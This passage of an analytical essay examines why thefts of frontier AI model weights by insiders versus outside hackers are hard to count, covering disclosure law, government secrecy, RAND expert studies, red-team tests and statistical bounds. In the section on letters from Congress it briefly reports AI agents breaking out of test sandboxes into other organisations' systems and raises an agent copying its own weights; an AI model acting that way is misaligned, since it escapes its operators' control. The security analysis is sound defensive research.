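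However, a developer would find it more embarrassing to announce a theft of weights than to announce distillation, because the thieves would have got past the defences around its most valuable files. Its readiness to complain about distillation is therefore weak evidence that it would announce a theft of weights.

### What security companies choose to publish

Companies that sell protection against hackers publish free reports on the groups they track. Researchers and governments rely heavily on these reports, but the companies choose which cases to write about. Maschmeyer, Deibert and Lindsay's *A tale of two cybers* examines 700 reports from 2009 to 2018, 629 from security companies and 71 from independent research centres.

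Maschmeyer and colleagues regard the free reports mainly as advertising for private reports and protection services. From public statements, earlier research and an interview with a researcher at a security company, they identified three things that make a case worth publishing: an unusual technique, a prominent victim and a prominent attacker. They then tested whether the reports neglected charities, activists and journalists, who can rarely afford expensive protection.

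Of the 629 commercial reports, 82 (13%) discussed attacks on civil society, and 22 made them the main subject. The Russian military hacking group APT28 appeared in 57 commercial reports, 15 of which mentioned civil society. Yet in one of the group's phishing campaigns, civil society accounted for 21% of the targets, almost as large a share as governments.

Commercial reports were also skewed in which attackers they covered. When they attributed an attack on civil society to a state, they named China, Russia or Iran in 35 of 40 cases, compared with 6 of 17 for the independent centres. Maschmeyer and colleagues don't treat the independent reports as a fair sample, because the centres set out to study attacks on civil society. But the comparison shows that security companies were leaving out attacks that others could find.

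By these criteria, a break-in by Chinese hackers at a leading AI company would be an ideal subject for a report, especially if they had used a new kind of backdoor. A case in which an employee copied files using their own account would involve no new technique or famous group. Published threat reports are therefore likely to cover more thefts by outsiders than by insiders, even if both steal equally often. But the victim can prevent publication, because a security company that wants more clients can't reveal a client's breach without permission.

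Security start-ups sometimes publicise break-ins they have carried out. According to the Indian Express, Hacktron AI announced that its researchers had got into OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts in July 2026 and reached some internal systems, including the company's main code repository. OpenAI says the repository doesn't contain model weights. In October another start-up, Cathedral Systems, said it had broken into Anthropic and reached Slack channels where staff discussed sensitive details of the company's models. A small company can win customers by announcing a break-in, but spies who got equally far would keep it secret.

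### What the law requires

Most US data-breach laws protect people whose personal information has been stolen, so the theft of model weights alone may not trigger them. Four newer sets of rules come closer to covering weight theft, though one of them, New York's, had not taken effect as of December 2026.

| Rules | Who must report | Is theft of weights enough by itself? | Deadline | Who receives the report | Does the public see it? |
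|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEC Item 1.05 | Companies listed in the US | Only if it is material to investors | Four business days after the company decides it is material | The SEC | Yes |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | No; someone must die or suffer injury | 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | The state's Office of Emergency Services | Only in anonymised annual summaries, from 2027 |
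| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Large developers of similar models | Apparently not; it largely follows California | 72 hours | An office in the state's Department of Financial Services | Probably only in summaries |
| EU Code of Practice | Signatories whose models could pose systemic risks | Yes, as a serious cybersecurity breach | Five days for a first report | The EU's AI Office and, where relevant, national authorities | No |

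Of the four, only the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, requires individual reports to be public. A listed company must describe a material incident on Form 8-K. Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta have to comply, but OpenAI and Anthropic don't while they remain private.

Whether a company must disclose a cybersecurity incident depends largely on whether the incident is "material". Mondaq's *SEC Issues Proposed Rules On Public Company Cybersecurity Disclosures*, which describes the 2022 draft, explains that an incident is material if a reasonable shareholder would probably consider it important. The disclosure deadline runs from the day the company decides that the incident is material. The final rule, adopted in 2023, kept both this definition and the deadline's starting point. Google's lawyers might argue that stolen weights aren't material because Google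 still has the model, customers notice no difference and a newer model will replace it within months, though other lawyers could reasonably disagree.

The final rule also lets the US Attorney General postpone disclosure that would seriously endanger national security or public safety. The government might well use that power if a foreign state stole a leading model. A company that does report must describe the incident's nature, scope, timing and likely effects, but it could do so without saying whether an insider or a hacker was responsible.

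Banks have been trying to abolish the requirement. LexBlog reports that five banking associations petitioned the SEC in May 2025, arguing that public disclosure conflicts with rules on confidential reporting. In January 2026, SEC chairman Paul Atkins asked for comments on reforming the disclosure rules. *ABA, associations offer recommendations for revising SEC cybersecurity disclosures* (ABA Banking Journal, 2026) reports that five associations replied in April that the SEC should scrap Item 1.05 and return to a looser, principles-based approach. That would give companies more discretion, and Amir and colleagues' findings suggest they would use it to hide the worse attacks.

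California's law covers private companies, but it treats unauthorised access to weights, or their removal, as a "critical safety incident" only if somebody dies or suffers bodily injury as a result. A spy agency that copied a model and used it to write software would probably never cause an injury that anyone could trace to the theft. Even when a developer has to report an incident, it must give only the date, a short description and the reason the incident qualifies. The law doesn't specifically require it to say who took the weights. The law also protects some employees who warn the authorities about catastrophic risks, which may help an employee in Aschenbrenner's position more than the reporting duty would.

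The bill that New York's legislature passed in 2025 had a broader rule. It listed the theft of weights as a reportable incident if the theft provided evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, even if nobody had been harmed yet. Amendments in 2026 brought the law much closer to California's and appear to have dropped that test.

The EU's code comes closest to requiring the information a researcher would want. It lists the removal of model weights as an example of a breach that developers must report, and it calls for an analysis of the cause, so EU officials could in principle learn how each theft happened. But signing the code is voluntary, and Meta has refused. The EU's AI Act obliges every provider of such models to report serious incidents, whether or not it has signed the code, though the Act is less explicit about stolen weights. The reports are confidential, so even if officials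 had a count of thefts by insiders and by hackers, outside researchers could not see it.

OpenAI's 2023 breach would probably stay secret under most of these rules. The company isn't listed, the hacker took no weights and nobody was injured, so neither the SEC's rule nor the state laws would apply. Its lawyers might decide that the EU's code applied, but that report would go only to officials. If the hacker had also taken the weights, OpenAI would have had a clear duty to tell EU officials, but these four sets of rules still wouldn't have required it to tell the public.

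### What governments keep back

Governments learn about some thefts from the victims and about others through their own spying. Announcing a theft they discovered by spying can reveal how they know about it. In 2015, hackers stole personal records of about 22 million people from the Office of Personnel Management, the US government's human resources agency. Senior officials hinted that China was responsible, but the government decided not to formally accuse it. Officials told reporters they were reluctant to reveal evidence that might expose America's own spying.

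An agency that has found an intruder may also keep quiet so it can keep watching. In 2014, Dutch intelligence officers broke into a Russian hacking group's network and a security camera that showed who came and went. They followed the group's attacks on American targets and warned the US government. The public learned of this from Dutch journalists in 2018. Exposing the hackers earlier would have ended a valuable source of information about them.

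Governments watch human spies in the same way. For about ten years, the FBI followed a network of Russian agents living in the United States under false identities, and it arrested ten of them in June 2010. A researcher counting publicly known spies in 2009 would have missed all ten, though the FBI knew who they were.

To stop a spy who works at an American company, the authorities usually have to arrest them or persuade the company to dismiss them. An arrest creates court records, and prosecutors can announce it. The US Department of Justice announced the arrest of Abdulrahman Alfozan, the OpenAI engineer accused of planting a recording device, four days after it happened. Such announcements warn other employees that the FBI may catch them and reassure companies that reporting a suspect is worthwhile. But officials can help a company remove hackers based abroad from its network without arresting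 anyone or making the intrusion public.

Diplomacy can also delay disclosure. A government negotiating with China over trade might postpone an accusation until after the talks, or threaten to publish one to gain a concession. It could do this with either a hacking campaign or a recruited employee, but it would have no such reason to wait if the insider had no foreign ties. Diplomatic caution is therefore more likely to delay reports of outside intrusions than of insider thefts, because most of the intrusions that experts worry about involve states, while only some insider thefts do.

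Breaches sometimes make the news even when officials say little about them. In November 2026, the CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence discovered a breach of an unclassified system they used to analyse public information. According to Hackaday (2026), officials haven't said who was responsible or whether the hackers took data, but people familiar with the investigation told reporters that early signs pointed to China. A dataset that requires an official statement would therefore leave the attacker blank, even if one that accepts anonymous sources would record a Chinese intrusion.

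Government secrecy therefore hides both insider theft and state hacking, but it probably hides more of the hacking. Hackers abroad seldom face trial, and the evidence against them is more likely to come from secret sources. This is only a tendency, since human spies can also stay out of the public record for a decade, as the Russian agents did. Nobody outside the agencies can measure how large the difference is.

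### Distillation and the things developers can log

In September 2026, the National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA published a warning about distillation. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that the agencies accused six China-based firms of running large-scale campaigns to extract abilities from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok.

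Developers are well placed to gather evidence of distillation because it happens on a service they run. Each question passes through their servers, where they can log its wording, the time, the account and the payment method. They can then search for patterns, such as thousands of accounts asking similar questions around the clock. When someone runs stolen weights, the developer gets no such records.

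This probably helps explain why officials have published much more about distillation than about weight theft. Distillation may also be far more common. But even if weight theft were fairly frequent, developers would find distillation easier to document. The number of official warnings about each is therefore a poor guide to how often each happens.

The September warning shows that the US government is willing to name Chinese firms in public. Its silence about stolen weights makes it only slightly less likely that officials know of a theft, because they could have reasons to keep one secret. Evidence from a company's customer logs can be published without exposing a secret source, but evidence of a weight theft might come from an agent in China or an intercepted message. The government might also want to keep watching the thieves.

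### Letters from Congress

Members of the US Congress have asked developers for some of the missing information. On 10 August 2026, dozens of them, led by Texas Democrat Greg Casar, demanded details of recent security failures at OpenAI and Anthropic. During a test in July, OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Anthropic had also disclosed that its models had broken into other organisations' systems.

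OpenAI and Anthropic both replied to Representative Casar, who published links to their answers. In *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026), published on 2 September, he called both replies insufficient. Neither company had released the logs he wanted. He acknowledged that OpenAI's reply revealed significant security errors, including weaknesses in the sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain the agents. He gave both companies until 15 September to provide more.

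Casar complained that Anthropic had failed to answer most of his questions. He had asked how many times in the past year a model used inside the company had acted outside its assigned container, and whether Anthropic had told any government body, any affected party or the public. He had also asked which internal systems a compromised model could reach. The answers would help outsiders judge whether an AI agent could copy its own weights or help someone else to do so. They would also give a rare measure of how many incidents a developer detects for each one it discloses. If a company had recorded twenty incidents and disclosed two, outsiders would know that its public record covered a tenth of those it knew about.

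Ro Khanna, who represents Silicon Valley and is the senior Democrat on the House committee that studies competition with China, asked more directly about weights. In letters dated 30 September, he asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI for data on every known attempt by China or other hostile actors to gain illegal access to their model weights, and asked how the companies defend against such theft. Alper reported that the companies didn't immediately respond to Reuters' requests for comment.

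Neither congressman could force the companies to reply, because members of the minority party can't issue subpoenas on their own. A company that answered Khanna might insist on confidentiality, with some justification, since a detailed list of failed attacks could help future attackers.

Even with full answers, it would be hard to compare insiders with hackers. Khanna asked about attempts, which are a poor guide to successful thefts. Companies might also count attempts differently, with one including every suspicious login and another only organised campaigns. His focus on China and other hostile actors could also exclude some insiders, such as an engineer who copied the weights to start a business rather than to help Chinese intelligence.

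## Expert judgement and security tests

People who investigate thefts at AI companies and intelligence agencies know of cases that never become public. Researchers can ask for their judgement without asking for the secrets behind it. Companies can also stage thefts by paying a team to try to steal the weights, or by having an employee try. Either approach might fill some of the gaps in court files, investigations and disclosures.

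### How RAND scored the attackers

The best-known expert study is RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights*, which Sella Nevo and five co-authors published in 2024. They read academic papers, official documents, security reports and news stories, and interviewed 32 experts. Fourteen were senior staff at leading AI companies, including eight who worked in security. Six were government specialists in information security, six came from the security industry, and four were independent AI experts with experience at leading AI organisations. Only two specialised in insider threats.

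RAND used this material to compile its 38 attack methods. A method qualified if RAND found a real attack that had used it, if most experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several experts testified that attackers had used it secretly. Under the last rule, RAND could use private knowledge, but it relied on that rule for only a few advanced methods that some states use.

RAND then estimated how likely each of its five classes of attacker was to succeed with each method. The experts gave their own estimates, commented on provisional scores and argued about them at workshops. Most commented on only a minority of the methods, so the final scores are a rough "center of mass" of opinion, not true averages. A score of 1 means a chance of success of up to 20%, each further point adds another 20 percentage points, and 5 means more than 80%. These are five of the 38 rows:

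| Method | Amateurs | Opportunistic professionals | Crime syndicates or insiders | Standard state operations | Top-priority state operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deceiving staff | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Finding an unknown software flaw | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Bribery and cooperation | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Extortion | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Placing a job candidate | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |

Here, a single operation succeeds if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, even if it doesn't obtain them. The target is an average technology company with basic security. A leading AI developer should be harder to attack, and its extra defences may stop outsiders more often than staff, or the reverse.

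RAND also leaves unclear whose chances the scores describe, referring in one place to the most capable attacker in each class and in another to an arbitrary one. The difference matters most in the middle column, which combines crime syndicates with insiders. The 4 in the row for unknown software flaws is probably the syndicate's score, because a syndicate is far more likely to find such a flaw than an unhappy researcher, who may not need one.

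None of the 38 method names describes an employee who decides on their own to copy the weights. RAND treats that employee as a type of attacker, and bribery as a method attackers use. The table therefore can't show whether an insider acting alone is more likely to succeed than a hacker.

### Why a feasible attack may still be rare

Feasibility is the chance that an attempt works, but the frequency of successful attacks also depends on how many attempts there are. Syndicates score 4 for both bribery and finding an unknown flaw. If each attempt had a 70% chance of success, syndicates that tried bribery three times and looked for flaws 30 times would succeed about twice with bribes and 21 times with flaws. Swapping the number of attempts would reverse those results without changing the scores.

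Mandiant's findings about North Korean IT workers show why it is hard to check the scores against real cases. Investigators know of many who were hired, but to calculate the success rate they would also need to know how many applicants companies rejected.

For top-priority state operations, every method in the table above gets a 5, so the scores don't separate the two routes. A state that can probably succeed either way will choose partly by cost, speed and the risk of getting caught. The experts were supposed to allow for an attacker's willingness to use a method, but a single score can't show which workable method a state would prefer.

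The number of methods in each category depends on how finely RAND divided them, so it doesn't measure risk. Five of the 38 methods (13%) fall under human intelligence, while seven fall under unauthorised physical access, one of which is a military takeover.

RAND acknowledges that its experts disagreed even more about how often attackers use each method, and which attackers do so, than about feasibility. On feasibility, they largely agreed about ordinary hacking and weaker attackers, but they agreed less about states and gave very varied answers about human intelligence and supply chains. Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that some experts thought standard industry practice would keep out even the most capable states, while others thought no physically possible defence would. He considered the first view clearly wrong, and thought the second was overstated because countries have sometimes failed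 to get information they wanted.

So the experts agree least about the attackers and methods for which the public record is thinnest.

### The 2026 study of algorithmic insights

RAND's second study, by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, deals with the theft of know-how. Twenty experts took part in a workshop in May 2025, ten in San Francisco and ten in their own time. They completed worksheets beforehand, and the researchers also held eight 45-minute interviews. The researchers labelled the notes and transcripts by theme to compare the reasons people gave as well as their ratings.

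Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' main addition was to ask experts about defences as well as attacks. They calculated "gap scores", which compare what the experts thought an attacker could do with how well they thought the proposed defences would work. A large gap suggested that a security level was too weak or too strong. Gap scores are useful for deciding what to protect, but they are no better than the 2024 scores as evidence of how often anyone attacks.

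The new ratings may also mean something different from the 2024 ones. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say they asked for yes-or-no answers and converted the combined results to a five-point scale, although they also describe the experts as rating attacks from 1 to 5. Suppose all twenty experts think an attack has a 55% chance of working, which is a 3 on the 2024 scale. If each expert instead answers "yes, it's feasible", and the conversion follows the share of yes answers, the attack gets a 5. That 5 measures agreement among experts, not the attacker's chance of success.

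The choice of experts can influence the results too. Some participants from traditional cybersecurity questioned whether advanced physical protections were worth the cost, while most of those from intelligence thought them essential against states. Three of the twenty participants specialised in human intelligence, a larger share than the two insider-threat specialists among RAND's 32 interviewees in 2024. That might have contributed to human intelligence ranking as the top concern, though a better explanation is probably that know-how leaks easily in conversation.

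Brass-Gershovich and colleagues published the study in July 2026, fourteen months after the workshop, so its expert judgements date from the spring of 2025.

### How many independent opinions there are

Many of the 32 experts have probably learned from the same cases, which makes their scores weaker evidence than their number suggests. RAND looked for known attacks to support each method. It also discarded an expert's score if known cases directly contradicted it, for example if the expert thought a class of attackers couldn't do something they had already done several times. That is sensible, but it means the scores partly depend on the public record. Hacking has a much larger public record than recruitment, so the rule probably removed low scores for hacking more often.

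Nevo is more confident about attackers when more of their attacks are on record. He told Rodriguez and Harris that he had a good sense of what low-level attackers could do, because there were tens of thousands of examples a year, but that there was huge uncertainty about the most capable ones. The examples he gave of hackers and spies, such as SolarWinds and Ana Montes, were already public. Someone who had read about those cases might feel that an expert who cited them had confirmed their view, even though both were relying on the same evidence.

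There is a standard formula for how much shared information reduces the value of a group's opinion. Let *r* be the correlation between the experts' errors, from 0 if they are unrelated to 1 if they are identical. The average of *n* opinions is then as precise as the average of this many independent ones:

*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

With a correlation of 0.2 between their errors, 32 experts are about as informative as 4.4 independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, the figure falls to about 1.9. Nobody has measured the correlation for experts on weight theft, so these values are only illustrations. Interviewing more people who have read the same reports helps very little, because at a correlation of 0.2 even a thousand experts would be less informative than five independent ones.

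The studies also share people. Nevo led the 2024 study and is an author of both the 2026 study and *AI Security Priorities*, by Gekker and colleagues. Three of Nevo's co-authors on that paper, Vijay Bolina, Lisa Einstein and Nicole Nichols, were among the experts RAND thanked in 2024. This overlap is normal in a small field, and the people involved may well be the best qualified. Even so, agreement among the three publications is weaker evidence than agreement among three unconnected groups would be.

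RAND's interviewees in 2024 agreed that insiders were a significant source of risk. Most of them worked in information security, and we might expect them to worry mainly about hackers. Their agreement is therefore a good reason to take insiders seriously, but it doesn't show that insiders are the greater risk.

### Claims from private knowledge

In 2025, Jeremie and Edouard Harris of Gladstone AI, a US company that has advised the government on AI risks, published *America's Superintelligence Project*. They drew on conversations with people from the intelligence world, data-centre specialists and AI researchers, many of them unnamed. They reported hearing of an attack on a leading US technology company's AI data centre in which the attackers stole intellectual property. They also described security weaknesses at OpenAI that staff had reported but the company had left unfixed for months. OpenAI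 told *TIME* magazine that the claims appeared to be outdated.

The data-centre attack could be one of the most important cases on record, but it is hard to use. Without the company's name, outsiders can't find out whether the attackers took weights or had help from an employee. They also can't tell whether they already know the incident under another description, so a researcher who added it to a list might count it twice. The claims about OpenAI are easier to interpret, but they concern opportunities for theft, which are a reason to improve security but not evidence that anyone stole weights.

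The AI 2027 Security Forecast, also from 2025, accompanies a scenario by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors. They ran about 25 tabletop exercises and took comments from more than 100 people, but the comments were on the whole scenario, so they aren't a survey of security specialists about who steals weights. The forecast uses RAND's five security levels and puts the leading US developer in 2025 at about the second, which should stop most opportunistic professionals. This estimate can't show whether insiders or criminal hackers pose the greater risk, because RAND's third level is the first meant to stop either.

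In the scenario, China steals a leading model's weights in early 2027 with the help of an employee's administrator access. The employee might be friendly, coerced or unwitting. Under the definitions used here, the theft is a mixed case if the employee knowingly helps and an outside intrusion if they are tricked, so even an imagined theft doesn't have a single clear route. If no such theft is reported in spring 2027, that won't prove the forecast wrong, because a real one might stay secret for years.

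A good reply to this scepticism is that some experts know more than the public. OpenAI's staff knew about the 2023 breach about fifteen months before newspapers reported it. RAND completed its study during that time, so any OpenAI security staff it interviewed could have known about an intrusion that no outside researcher could have counted. Government experts may know of many more. Ignoring experts because they can't publish their evidence would discard some of the best information available.

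But private knowledge is also incomplete. A company's head of security mostly sees what happens at that company, and government officials see more of whichever threat they investigate, whether spies or hackers. None of them sees undetected thefts. Inside access doesn't guarantee the right explanation either. Microsoft, for example, had to correct its published account of how its key was stolen. The experts Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked better sharing of information and incidents as the second-highest priority in AI security, which they would have had less reason to do if their own information were complete.

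An outsider can reasonably give some weight to an expert who claims to know of secret cases, but can't tell how much is warranted. Two officials with different clearances might sincerely give opposite answers about whether insiders or hackers pose the greater risk, and the public would have no way to tell who was right.

### What a staged theft can measure

In a penetration test, specialists try to break into a company's systems with its permission. A red team does this while imitating a particular kind of attacker. (In AI, "red-teaming" often means probing what a model can do instead.) In a simulated insider exercise, the tester starts with an employee's access and tries to steal a protected file or a harmless substitute.

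These exercises measure how often the testers succeed and how often the defenders notice. The detection rate is especially valuable because the testers know about every success, including those the company missed. Nobody has a complete list of real thefts to compare with the company's alarms.

Test results apply only to the conditions of the test, and Nevo described to Rodriguez and Harris several ways those conditions can mislead. A defender will look better at detection than it really is if it knows a test is coming, or if the testers are paid only for getting in and so have no reason to hide. Some companies had told him that testers always got in but were always caught, which is less reassuring if the testers weren't trying to avoid notice. A team's failure to get in within a few weeks is also little evidence that a state would fail if it kept trying for years.

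To imitate a strong attacker more cheaply, a company can give testers a head start, such as login details or information about its defences. Nevo warned against dismissing the testers' success as unrealistic, because a capable attacker could do the work that the head start replaces. But the head start makes it harder to tell which kind of attacker the test represents. A tester who begins with an employee's login could represent a dishonest employee or a hacker who has stolen the password. A poor result suggests that the company is vulnerable to both, but does not show which attack is more likely.

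Some ways of recruiting insiders are almost impossible to test. A company can check whether staff report a suspicious approach, but it can't threaten their families or wait years to see whether a planted employee gets caught. Tests are therefore likely to provide more evidence about technical break-ins than about blackmail and long-term spying.

The number of tests is usually small too. If a company staged ten thefts and detected eight, the 95% confidence interval for its detection rate would run from about 44% to 97%, even if the tests were a fair sample of real attacks.

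AI companies have published very little about the results of such tests. The closest public evidence is the break-ins that Hacktron AI and Cathedral Systems announced, and neither start-up is known to have reached any weights. Published results could make security look worse or better than it is, depending on who publishes them, because a start-up has little reason to announce a failed break-in and a developer has little reason to publish a test it did badly in.

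Better standards for testing would help. The experts Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked specifications for top-tier red-teaming second in cost-effectiveness among all priorities. Three of the authors work for Irregular, a company that sells red-teaming to AI developers, and Irregular helped design the interviews and the workshop. Gekker and colleagues disclose this, and RAND asked independent reviewers to look for bias. The recommendation may well be right, but Irregular would benefit from it.

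However good security tests become, they cannot measure how often real attempts occur, because the company decides how many test attempts to run. Suppose tests show that insiders get away with the weights in 40% of attempts and outside hackers in 5%. If hackers make 20 real attempts for every one by an insider, hackers succeed 2.5 times as often. But if insiders make five attempts for every 20 by hackers, the same test results mean that insiders succeed twice as often.

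A company could try to count real attempts by planting decoys, which RAND recommends from its third security level upwards. A decoy is a fake file or system that nobody has a legitimate reason to use, so anyone who opens it attracts attention. But an engineer who works with the weights every day may know which files are real and avoid the decoys, while a hacker new to the network is more likely to open one. The company would then record more attempts by hackers than by insiders, even if the true numbers were equal.

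## What can be inferred from incomplete counts

Every kind of public evidence probably misses insider thefts and outside intrusions at different rates. Simple arithmetic shows what we can still infer from the public cases, and how much the comparison depends on uncounted thefts.

### From public cases to actual thefts

Let *N* be the number of thefts by a given route and *v* that route's visibility. If insiders commit 20 thefts and each has a 40% chance of becoming a public case, we should expect eight public cases. In general, the expected number of public cases, *K*, is:

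*K* = *vN*

Rearranging gives *N* = *K* ÷ *v*. Dividing the result for intrusions by the result for insiders gives:

*N*(intrusion) ÷ *N*(insider) = [*K*(intrusion) ÷ *K*(insider)] × [*v*(insider) ÷ *v*(intrusion)]

Anyone can work out the first bracket from public cases. The second corrects for the difference in visibility, and nobody has measured it.

Take an invented record of eight insider cases and two intrusions:

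| Insider visibility | Intrusion visibility | Insider thefts | Intrusions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 20 | 5 |
| 0.4 | 0.1 | 20 | 20 |
| 0.4 | 0.05 | 20 | 40 |

Every row uses the same public record, in which insider thefts outnumber intrusions by four to one. In the implied totals, insider thefts still lead by four to one in the top row, but they trail by two to one in the bottom row. The recorded lead is four to one, so the ranking flips once insider thefts are more than four times as visible as intrusions.

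Changes over time are just as hard to interpret. *From Outside Assaults to Insider Threats* (2025), a report on Chinese espionage by the Washington think tank ITIF, cites the security company FireEye's count of network compromises by Chinese state-backed groups, which fell from 60 in early 2013 to fewer than 10 by mid-2016. The groups may have broken in far less often, or, as Adam Segal of the Council on Foreign Relations warned, they may have broken in just as often but become better at hiding. CSIS's list of Chinese espionage cases shows an increase after 2009, which CSIS says could reflect more spying or more reporting by a US government that had become more willing to name China.

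Bradshaw and Blei (2024), in *A Bayesian Model of Underreporting for Sexual Assault on College Campuses*, faced this problem with far more data. US colleges must publish the number of sexual assaults reported to them each year, and the total rose by nearly 50% between 2014 and 2018. That could mean more assaults or more victims coming forward. A college with 100 assaults and a 10% reporting rate receives ten reports on average, and so does one with 20 assaults and a 50% rate. Bradshaw and Blei had 11,369 annual records from 1,973 colleges, and they still needed outside information to separate the two explanations. *Analysis and Methods to Mitigate Effects of Under-reporting in Count Data* (2021) describes the same difficulty with public-health records of injuries and birth defects.

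The formula also describes an average, and real counts vary around it. If thefts become public independently of one another, a count of two intrusions is compatible with an expected count from about 0.24 to 7.2. This is the 95% confidence interval for a Poisson count, the standard model for rare events. At a visibility of exactly 0.05, that range would correspond to between 5 and 144 intrusions.

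Wrongly labelled cases add another error. Suppose there were 20 insider thefts with a visibility of 0.4 and 40 intrusions with a visibility of 0.05, and investigators publicly blamed an insider for a further 5% of the intrusions. The expected public record would then show ten insider cases and two intrusions. A researcher who knew both visibilities but not about the mistakes would estimate 25 insider thefts instead of 20. Cases that involve both an insider and an intrusion need their own count and visibility, or they will distort the estimate for one of the other two categories.

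### Working with a range of visibilities

Nobody can defend an exact figure for either visibility, but a range may be defensible. If insider visibility lies between 0.1 and 0.8, the eight insider cases imply between 10 and 80 thefts. If intrusion visibility lies between 0.02 and 0.5, the two intrusions imply between 4 and 100. The true ratio could then be anywhere from 20 insider thefts for every intrusion (80 ÷ 4) to 10 intrusions for every insider theft (100 ÷ 10).

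Economists call this partial identification. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (Manski, 2026) defines a quantity as partially identified when the data and assumptions narrow it to a set of values smaller than the logically possible range but larger than a single point. The range from 0.05 to 10 rules out some claims, such as that intrusions outnumber insider thefts by fifty to one. But it can't show which route is more common, because it includes values both above and below 1.

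More cases of the same kind wouldn't narrow the range. A record of 800 insider cases and 200 intrusions would give exactly the same one. Manski says that only better data can reduce this sort of uncertainty, unlike sampling error, which shrinks as a sample grows. The *2026 DBIR* (2026), a survey of data breaches by the telecoms company Verizon, has both kinds of error. It covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches, so its sampling error is at most about 0.9 percentage points. But Verizon acknowledges that classified breaches are less likely to enter its data, and adding another 22,000 unclassified breaches wouldn't fix that.

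We can get a single answer by assuming that the hidden thefts have the same mix of routes as the public ones. Statisticians call such data "missing at random". In the invented record, this means assuming that both routes are equally visible, which gives 20 insider thefts and 5 intrusions. Manski considers the assumption rarely credible outside a well-run experiment. It is especially doubtful for weight theft, because the route affects the thief's chances of getting caught.

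Without the assumption, we can put only wide bounds on the share of thefts that were intrusions. Suppose we knew there had been 50 thefts in all, of which only the ten in our record became public. Two of those ten were intrusions, and anywhere from none to all of the 40 hidden thefts could have been too. Intrusions would then make up between 4% (2 of 50) and 84% (42 of 50) of the total. The width of that range, 80 percentage points, equals the share of thefts that stayed hidden, so to narrow it to 20 points, four out of five thefts would have to become public.

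Researchers have long complained that ranges like this are too wide to be useful. According to *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), the statistician William Cochran applied the idea to surveys with missing answers in the 1950s but abandoned it because the results were often so conservative. Stronger assumptions narrow the range but make the conclusion less believable, which Manski calls the Law of Decreasing Credibility. If we assume that insider thefts are at least as visible as intrusions, the bottom of the range rises from 0.05 to 0.25, and either route could still be more common. If we assume that they are at least five times as visible, the bottom rises to 1.25, which makes intrusions more common. But anyone who ranks insiders first can reject that assumption, and we can't prove them wrong from the public record.

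### When there are no public thefts

There is no confirmed theft of a leading model's weights, so the public counts for insiders and hackers are both zero. The formula for the ratio then gives zero divided by zero, which is undefined.

Silence still tells us something, because a large number of fairly visible thefts would probably have produced at least one public case. If the expected number of public cases is *vN*, the Poisson model gives the probability of seeing none as e^(−*vN*). That probability falls to 5% when *vN* is about 3. The 95% upper bound on the expected number of thefts is therefore:

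*N* ≈ 3 ÷ *v*

The bound is 7.5 thefts at a visibility of 0.4 and 60 at a visibility of 0.05. If insider thefts are more visible than intrusions, the lack of public cases sets a much lower upper bound on the number of insider thefts.

Sixty is the largest number of intrusions consistent with no public cases at that visibility. The true number could be zero for both routes, so the bounds don't show that there have been more intrusions. They also depend entirely on how visible each route is. If intrusions were more visible than insider thefts, they would have the tighter bound.

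The absence of public cases can seem to favour one route to someone who already has firm views about visibility. Suppose we knew that five thefts had taken place, all by the same unknown route. If insider thefts have a visibility of 0.4, the chance that all five stayed hidden is 0.6⁵, or about 8%. If intrusions have a visibility of 0.05, it is 0.95⁵, or about 77%. The absence of public cases would then favour intrusions by about ten to one. Someone who swapped the two visibilities would favour insiders by the same ratio.

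Recent thefts also raise the bound. Discovery can take years, so a theft from last month has had little chance to become public. If half of all thefts have a visibility of 0.4 and the other half, being recent, have a visibility of only 0.1, the average visibility is 0.25 and the bound rises from 7.5 to 12.

### Estimating hidden thefts from two lists

Biologists can estimate how many fish live in a lake without counting them all. They catch some, mark them and put them back, then catch a second batch and count how many are marked. Researchers use the same method, called capture–recapture, to estimate the number of people with a disease from incomplete medical lists. In principle, it could also be used to estimate the number of thefts from incomplete records.

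Suppose one list contains 20 thefts, another contains 15, and five appear on both. The second list includes five of the 20 thefts on the first, or a quarter. If it also includes a quarter of all thefts, the total is 15 ÷ ¼, or 60. The two lists contain 30 different thefts between them, so another 30 would be on neither list.

This calculation, the Lincoln–Petersen estimator, works only if being on one list doesn't change a theft's chance of being on the other. *Estimation of population size based on capture recapture designs and evaluation* (2021) explains that researchers have to make assumptions of this kind because they have no data on cases missing from every list.

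With thefts, the assumption could fail in either direction. Journalists report on trials, so a list of court cases and a list of news stories would overlap too much. If the two lists shared ten cases instead of five, the estimate would fall to 30, though the true number hadn't changed. The FBI may arrest a suspect or keep watching them, so a list of prosecutions and a secret list of people under surveillance would share few names. If they shared only one, the estimate would rise to 300. *Dependence-robust confidence intervals for capture-recapture surveys* (2020) describes both problems in other fields. For instance, death certificates and hospital records both tend to include the more severe cancer cases, while some lists exclude anyone who is already on another.

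Even when two lists are compiled independently, the estimate will be too low if both are more likely to include thefts by careless thieves. Suppose careless thieves commit 50 of 100 thefts and careful ones commit the rest, and each list includes half of the careless thefts but only one in twenty of the careful ones. On average, each list will contain 27.5 thefts, and about 12.6 will appear on both. The estimate is then 27.5² ÷ 12.6, or about 60, which is 40 too few. Almost all the overlap consists of careless thefts, which makes the lists look more complete than they are. According to *Population Size Estimation with Many Lists and Heterogeneity* (2024), ignoring such differences can bias the estimate in arbitrary ways.

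The method cannot estimate thefts that no list could record. If spies had copied weights another 100 times without leaving a trace, the lists and the estimate would be the same.

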